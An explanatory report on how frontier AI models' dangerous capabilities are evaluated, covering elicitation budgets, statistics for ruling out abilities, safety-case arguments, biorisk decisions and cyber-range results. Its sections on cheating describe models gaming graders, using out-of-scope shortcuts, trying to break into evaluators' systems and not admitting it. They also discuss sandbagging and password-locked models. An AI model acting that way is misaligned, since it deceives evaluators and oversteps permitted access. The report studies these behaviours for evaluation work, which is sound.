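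AISI calculated time horizons on its cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. The horizon of the most capable models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million.

The cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose a model from a year earlier had a horizon of 30 minutes under the cap and 90 minutes without it (invented figures). Under the cap, the rise from 30 minutes to 2 hours is two doublings in a year. Without it, the rise from 90 minutes to 14 hours is about 3.2 doublings, so the trend is roughly 60 per cent steeper. AISI found a difference of about that size for models released over the previous year. A developer that used the capped trend to decide how often to test would leave too small a safety buffer.

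A cap is still useful because, as METR points out, a low budget can distinguish models that would otherwise all score near the top. METR quotes AISI as saying that without its 2.5-million-token cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. In May 2026, AISI reported that the longest task in this set would take a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation beyond the available tasks and less reliable than the 2-hour one.

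The curves may also understate what models can do with small budgets. McFadyen and colleagues worked out the results for smaller budgets from when each long run first succeeded, rather than running a separate test at every budget. METR notes that an agent might plan differently if it knew that it had little time. Runs planned for a small budget might therefore have done better than the curves suggest, in which case the curves overstate the benefit of extra tokens. METR says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

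AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks, and it is developing ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a test until the score rises may be measuring luck. If 20 prompts each give a model a 50 per cent chance of success on each of 25 tasks, the best of them will typically score nearly 70 per cent by chance. An evaluator who picks that prompt and reports its score on the same tasks will overstate the model's true success rate.

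AISI's Science of Evaluations team introduced a structured protocol, in the form of a checklist, across the institute in mid-2025 to prevent such mistakes and make experiments comparable. Researchers first establish a baseline so they can tell how much the elicitation added. They choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They keep information about the final test tasks from leaking into development, and they record what failed as well as what worked so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also covers elicitation work such as fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly and trying the full range of prompting techniques. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms.

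*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers to AISI's protocol for dividing the tasks into three sets and suggests starting proportions. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for early exploration, 72 for trying out prompts and settings, and 24 for the final score. Nobody looks at the last 24 until the prompts and settings are final. The evaluator also records the settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones, so that a reader can judge whether the model had a fair chance.

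This protects the score but makes it less precise, since each of the 24 final tasks is worth about 4 percentage points. The network says the proportions are only a rule of thumb and that an evaluator with a very large set of tasks can reserve a smaller share for tuning.

METR's guidelines also include checks on the evaluator's work. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the elicitation may have fitted the practice tasks too closely. Evaluators can also apply the whole procedure to a familiar model to see whether the score is reasonable. Or they can apply it to a model built to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether the procedure uncovers that ability.

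### How much effort is enough?

Some evaluators try to match a realistic attacker, and others try to find the most a model can do with any level of resources. Suppose each attempt at a network attack costs $10 and succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A gang with $500 can afford 50 attempts and has a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. A state agency with $100,000 can afford 10,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed, and it could also hire engineers to build a better harness. An evaluator who modelled only the gang would underestimate the danger from the state, while one who modelled only the state would overestimate what most criminals could do.

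The expected cost of a success in this example is $10 divided by 0.01, or $1,000. AISI and Irregular calculate this figure from real runs by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success is high at very small token budgets because very few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible stopping point for estimating what an attack would cost. Finding the most a model can do calls for testing beyond that point, because an attacker with plenty of money may be willing to pay more for a harder target.

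The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises underestimation and matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported elicitation methods such as tools and repeated attempts for their 2025 models. It found no mention of elicitation for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell how far their scores fall short of what the models can do.

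How far an evaluator should push a model depends on the claim being tested. If a capability threshold concerns help to novices, the evaluator should include the tools and money that novices have. An evaluator who wants to rule out an ability altogether needs to get close to the model's best possible performance or get a result well below the threshold. METR recommends that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that a second team ideally then try to find one. This is a better test of effort than counting hours, though it shows only that two teams failed to find an improvement.

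Any such judgement can also go out of date after release, as harnesses improve and cheaper tokens let attackers afford longer runs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing access. But developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so they have to leave a larger margin for later improvements when they release those models. AISI thinks elicitation experiments might help forecast future capabilities, because what takes specialists much effort today may come easily to ordinary users later.

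### A developer's advice to its evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to say which kind of claim they are testing, because different claims need different set-ups. To learn what a model can do, they should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness for all models or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon work as an example of a suitable fixed set-up. To test safeguards, evaluators should build the strongest credible attack for a particular kind of attacker. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that kept reapplying a method of getting past them.

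OpenAI wants reports to describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the number of attempts, the tokens, time and money spent, and the checks for faulty results. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the report should call the result a lower limit. It should also consider the expected cost of a success, since an attack that rarely works may still be affordable. McFadyen and colleagues recommend something similar. A reader could use this information to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

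OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators test its models. Its call for strong elicitation is credible partly because higher scores can oblige it to add costly safeguards. It asks evaluators of its own models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, which makes sense because many users rely on Codex. It also suggests the open-source Codex command-line tool as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, including those of other companies. That suggestion needs more caution. OpenAI developed the tool alongside its own models, so it may suit them better than its rivals' models, and evaluators should check whether the ranking changes with a different harness. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget in a safeguard test could exaggerate a problem. This is true for an attacker with little money, but the evaluator should set the limit because the company being tested would benefit from a low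 one.

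## How do test results become a verdict on a threshold?

Even the best elicitation only produces scores, and someone then has to decide whether those scores put the model above or below a capability threshold. In that decision, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a realistic simulated network once, and the evaluator confirms that it didn't cheat, the model has the ability, though perhaps not reliably. A failure suggests that the ability is missing only if the test resembled the real task, was no harder than it, and drew out the model's best performance.

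In its system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic distinguished between rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which aim to show that it has crossed one. Rule-out tests can be easier than the real task, since a model that doesn't know basic virology is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus. Passing such a test proves little, because the model may still be unable to do the rest of the work. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they require consistent success on demanding tasks and usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

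### The inability argument

A developer that wants to rule out a danger needs an argument connecting its scores to the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument", which claims that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. The researchers came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their example, the developer has to show that its model could not raise someone without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The argument depends on six main premises:

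1. The developer has identified the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm. It can concentrate on the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. But governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. The template relies on monitoring after release to catch new kinds, which may be too slow.
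2. The test tasks are a good proxy for the real ability. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on, and separate scores could miss what the model can do by combining skills.
3. The cut-off score matches a real level of skill. To set it, evaluators need to know how novices and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them. Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers.
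4. The test covers the ways an attacker could use the model. An attacker might build an agent that achieves more than a person chatting with the model would, so a test of only one of these could miss the danger.
5. The model scores below the cut-off. Mistakes in running or scoring the test could produce a low score, and so could bad luck over a small number of runs.
6. The low score reflects the model's limits and not weak elicitation or sandbagging. A state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has. Fine-tuning might also fail to bring out an ability that the model has.

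Goemans and colleagues call such weaknesses "defeaters". The template addresses several of them with a cautious cut-off, so that a modest improvement after release would not make the model dangerous. Some claims are still only assumptions, including that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low.

The template treats each premise as either true or false, and the researchers suggest that probabilities would be more accurate. If each of the six premises had a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If a premise failed, the model could still be safe, but the developer would no longer have shown that it was safe.

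### How many failures are enough?

The fifth premise depends partly on the number of runs. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent run, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n runs fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% |
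|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 50 | 6% | 36% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. If the true success rate is 2 per cent, an evaluator who stops after ten runs will see no success 82 per cent of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with the same model will succeed at least once 87 per cent of the time. The 87 per cent figure assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failed attempts do not alert the target.

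The error bars that evaluators usually report hide how uncertain the result of a small test is. The standard formula for the error in a success rate, √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), gives zero when every run fails, even if there were only ten runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, or a Bayesian method. After ten failures in ten runs, a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives an upper limit of 24 per cent, and the exact method gives 26 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious for general use, but an evaluator trying to rule out a serious danger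 has good reason to accept the extra caution.

The limits apply only to the conditions of the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) used the exact method to study rare harmful outputs at two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. It found no harmful outputs at one setting and four at the other. Ten attempts at each of five tasks also give less information about a model's general ability than one attempt at each of fifty tasks, because a model may always fail those five and succeed at others.

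Small samples also make models hard to compare. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that result is 7 to 65 per cent. If another model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, its interval would be 26 to 88 per cent. Two equally capable models with nine successes between them would show a gap at least that large 37 per cent of the time, so the evaluator could not conclude that the second model was better. Partial progress can be more informative than the number of complete successes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

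Evaluators can also concentrate their runs where results are uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that does this and stops testing where results are already precise or stable. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method of this kind that removed 57 to 97 per cent of the planned trials in an evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each. The method is more cautious about stopping early for weak models, because a rare success matters most for them.

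### Scores that are too high

Cheating can also make a model appear more dangerous than it is. CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that gives away the answer, for example by searching the internet for a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by writing code that passes the checks without doing the job. Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3 per cent of CAISI's records for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. That hardly changes an average score, but when an evaluator expects no successes, a single false one can reverse the verdict.

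Attempts to cheat are much more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating when it takes a shortcut to its goal that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Every model AISI tested for this cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched for solutions online, and others attacked systems that were not the target or probed the test software for the answer. AISI had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

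AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction to stronger models. It is also unclear how to score a run in which the model cheated. If evaluators count it as a success, they credit the model with work it did not do. If they count it as a failure, they assume the model could not have solved the task honestly. If they discard it, they may have too little data on the hardest tasks. Because of this scoring problem, METR trusted none of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a cyber test, the cheating may also demonstrate a dangerous skill, since getting into the evaluator's systems is hacking.

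Scores can be too high without any cheating. Some computational biology tasks were supposed to measure reasoning about new problems, but Anthropic found that Opus 4 could do very well on them by recalling or looking up published work. Grading errors can also inflate scores. If a grader wrongly passed 5 per cent of failed runs, a model with no ability would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one "success" in 50 runs. An evaluator should check a success before treating it as proof.

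### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators check a result by reading the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did during a run. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. It acknowledges that this assurance is limited, since a reviewer can miss a well-hidden shortcut.

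Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI has language models search them for cheating, and people then confirm each successful case. Evaluators also have to test these automatic reviewers. AISI advises comparing a sample of the reviewers' findings with human judgements, and using several people where the question is subjective. AISI checked its own cheating monitor against cases people had already identified, and treats the monitor's counts as lower limits.

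Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Suppose a model fails all 50 runs of a test, but it refused to start 15 of them and a broken tool ended another 5. Only 30 runs then count as evidence of inability, and the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate rises from 6 to almost 10 per cent.

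### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe levels of ability from dangerous ones. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a programming task from METR that required an efficient way to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic would have ruled out a certain level of software skill if fewer than 20 per cent of attempts had succeeded. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, in 8 of 29, so Anthropic stopped using the task to rule anything out. When a rule-out test is saturated, the developer loses one way of showing that a model is safe, though saturation does not show that the model is dangerous.

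By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete and objectively scored evaluations, according to the model's system card. Anthropic also placed less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out", partly because its rewritten policy called for an overall assessment of risk.

Harder tasks are the most direct replacement, but they may not stay hard for long. Anthropic introduced a test of designing and modelling biological sequences, and Mythos Preview nearly matched leading experts on it. Trials with people come closer to measuring uplift, but they take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities.

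Experts can judge things that can't be scored with a fixed answer key, such as whether a plan would work. In one trial, people with doctoral training in biology tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. None produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas specialists consistently produced largely feasible ones. This is useful evidence of a remaining gap, but it depends on a few people's opinions. Evidence from use, such as reports by Anthropic's staff on what the model does well and badly, covers more realistic work. Anthropic calls these reports "inherently subjective" and describes the trend in models' performance as noisy and backward-looking.

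A verdict based on such evidence is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, agreed that the model was probably below the higher threshold. But it noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. It also estimated that people working on one automated task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to review for other risks. The analysis proposed that an outside assessor see all the non-public data and publish its conclusions, which would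 be a reasonable minimum when a verdict depends so heavily on judgement.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when it could not decide whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. At the time, Anthropic's policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needed the higher level unless the company had established that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

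The evidence included a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The table compares this trial with three other tests.

| Test | How Anthropic interpreted the score | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
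|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk at 2.8 times the unaided score or less; significant extra risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1, for agents | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, for agents | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 questions | 17 questions |

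Opus 4 was below the limit for acceptable risk in the planning trial, but the groups were too small to establish that margin. The unaided group averaged 25 per cent, give or take 13 points, and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. If the unaided group had averaged 20 per cent, the ratio between the two scores would have been 3.15, above the limit. Opus 4 also passed the rule-in level on one virology task. Other results suggested lower risk, since every participant in the trial made critical errors and the knowledge score was far below the level of concern. A written plan is also a weak proxy for making a weapon, which takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

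Outside testers also influenced the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some of them found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 with filters that blocked a narrow range of dangerous biological information, offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters, and strengthened protection for the model's weights. It kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level of protection. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection and might remove it if further tests showed it was unnecessary.

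In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached this conclusion. The system card only partly explains this, because Anthropic kept some thresholds and results secret, though it shared its complete assessment with outside testers. The published results support Anthropic's limited claim, but they would not have supported a finding that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold.

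### Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

The more proof of danger evaluators require before judging a model to be above a threshold, the more dangerous models they will miss and the fewer false alarms they will raise. How much proof they should require depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that extra safeguards would cost a company and its users $50 million, and that a model above the threshold would cause an expected $10 billion of harm without them. If the safeguards would prevent half of that harm, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1 per cent ($50 million divided by $5 billion), so a company that was 95 per cent sure its model was below the threshold should still use them. Withholding the model might prevent all the harm but cost $2 billion, and would be justified only if that chance exceeded 20 per cent.

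Precautions against misuse also burden people with no harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, after tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The filters also stopped students, patients and doctors from getting the model's help with harmless questions. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. Professional researchers in virology and drug development still could not use the model for much of their work.

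Anthropic estimated that without the broad filters it would have had to delay the general release by weeks or months. Temporary precautions like these are easier to justify than permanent ones, because a company can relax them as evidence improves.

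## What have outside tests found about cyber-attack capability?

Evaluators can test cyber-attack skills fairly directly, because they can build a target network on their own computers and let a model attack it. AISI has tested these skills since 2023, starting with questions put to chatbots. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By the summer of 2026, several could take over a small simulated company network without help.

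### Puzzles and ranges

AISI's "narrow" tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the puzzles by the experience a person would typically need to solve them, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field.

A puzzle is easy to score because a program only checks whether the model found the hidden text. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, points out that the result is all or nothing. A model that nearly solves the puzzle gets the same score as one that never started, unless the evaluator adds checkpoints or reads the transcript. Puzzles also test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

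A cyber range is a simulated network with planted weaknesses that form a path from a starting point to a final goal. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack across it takes 32 steps. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI counts the steps a model completes and the attempts in which it reaches the final goal.

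Ranges therefore measure planning and persistence as well as security skill. This makes them more realistic but their results harder to interpret. When a model stalls halfway, the step count does not show whether the next step was too difficult or the model lost track of a long task.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI published its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The expert score below is AISI's own figure. The other figures are approximate readings of AISI's charts from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

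| Puzzle level | Experience a person would need | Token budget per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 2.5 million | About 95% |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 2.5 million | About 85% |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 50 million | About 93% |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 50 million | 73% |

The practitioner score is higher than the apprentice score, probably because the budget was 20 times larger. No model had completed any expert-level task before April 2025.

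With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview soon afterwards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it solved 71.4 per cent of the expert puzzles, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In April, AISI had published a figure for Mythos Preview about four points higher, so the three-point gap between the models means little.

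In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had now finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, but its success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it was more capable.

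### Results from July to November 2026

By July, The Last Ones was becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. An early version of Claude Opus 5 finished it in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings that Anthropic reproduced in the model's system card. By then, AISI had built a harder range, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic defences, such as running anti-virus software on every machine and blocking some outdated forms of network communication.

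No model had completed Doing Life. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, while Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5 had each reached step 21. AISI took this as further evidence that models can follow a planted path through a small network with basic protection and nobody responding to the attack. That interpretation is reasonable, though the last step may be the hardest. On Cooling Tower, Opus 5 captured at most three of the five flags, and Mythos Preview was still the only model to have finished.

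In September 2026, the security firm Irregular published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use current commercial and open-source products. Unlike ranges and puzzles, FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so the model may have to discover a flaw that nobody knew about. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
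|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they are not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the overall rise is better evidence than the score at any one level. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent and Sol's was 27 per cent. On a smaller set of evasion tasks, the two models were almost level, at 52 and 51 per cent.

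Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its usual protections in place, but OpenAI did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which company experts supervised the model without giving it ideas or directions. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also defeated the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

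Different test conditions may explain the disagreement. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet connection. Even so, the strongest published evidence that Astra can defeat hardened targets, a requirement for OpenAI's Critical threshold, comes from OpenAI rather than an outside evaluator.

Anthropic gave its own model a milder rating that month, placing Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower of the two cyber risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Models in the lower tier give meaningful help with known kinds of attack but need people to complete a large operation, while models in the upper tier work entirely on their own and develop new methods. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown new offensive methods. The two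 companies set different thresholds, so their ratings do not show which model is more dangerous.

The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same model with stronger safeguards; organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In Anthropic's own test of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 per cent. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). By late November, AISI had not published a separate post on the model's cyber abilities. Finding known flaws is a narrower test than a cyber range, and some of the flaws may have been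 in a model's training data.

### How fast is the ability growing?

AISI tracks progress by how long the puzzles that models can solve would take a human expert. Experts were timed on more than a third of the puzzles, and other experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates to calculate its 80 per cent time horizon, the length of puzzle it is expected to solve 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

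AISI finds the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the best horizon rises from h₀ to h₁ in t months, the doubling time is t / log₂(h₁/h₀). For instance, a rise from 15 minutes to an hour in ten months is two doublings, or one every five months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which would multiply it by 5.9 in a year. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate measurements of software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

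The February figure is out of date, though AISI had published no newer one by late November. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. Anthropic later concluded from its index of general ability that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the earlier pace. That index covers many subjects, so it does not show whether the same is true of cyber capability.

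AISI's puzzles are now too short to settle the question either. Only six would take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token budget, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. If a model never fails, evaluators cannot find the task length at which it would start to fail. AISI has so few long puzzles that adding more could raise or lower the estimate. The data do support the conclusion that the horizon has been doubling in months rather than years.

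### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so capable that it initially limited access to about 50 companies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software under Project Glasswing. Some critics called the restriction overblown or a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly and had been released more widely without catastrophe.

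Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding flaws in software from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The debate had often treated the two skills as one.

The evidence for a jump in exploit development was strong. Epoch combined about 15 cyber tests, most of which measure this skill, into a single index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so Mythos's lead over the trend is more certain than its lead over GPT-5.5. The index is not independent of AISI's findings, because AISI's ranges were among the tests that contributed most to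 the jump.

Part of the disagreement came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Many early comparisons used the weaker version, which AISI had tested first and which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and the stronger version.

Epoch was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model, and older models might have found many of these flaws with the same spending. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos.

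The sceptics' strongest evidence came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already searched it. With few flaws left to find, an excellent tool could not do much better there than a good one. The result still supports Epoch's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

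XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, had ten experts try Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. But XBOW found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money. This matters for judging the danger because attackers care about how much a working attack costs.

Epoch concluded that the cyber abilities of the Mythos models were not just hype, and the later range results fit that view. The absence of a catastrophe in the few months after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence against Epoch's conclusion. The public version's safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adapt, or the model may have been less useful to them than its scores suggested.

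### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards and restricted access can delay attackers only while the developer controls the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. The lag between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones is therefore the time defenders have to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can freely use similar abilities.

That time has been shrinking. AISI found that downloadable models released between January and September 2025 trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on AISI's puzzles. On AISI's ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. A broader assessment by CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in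 overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

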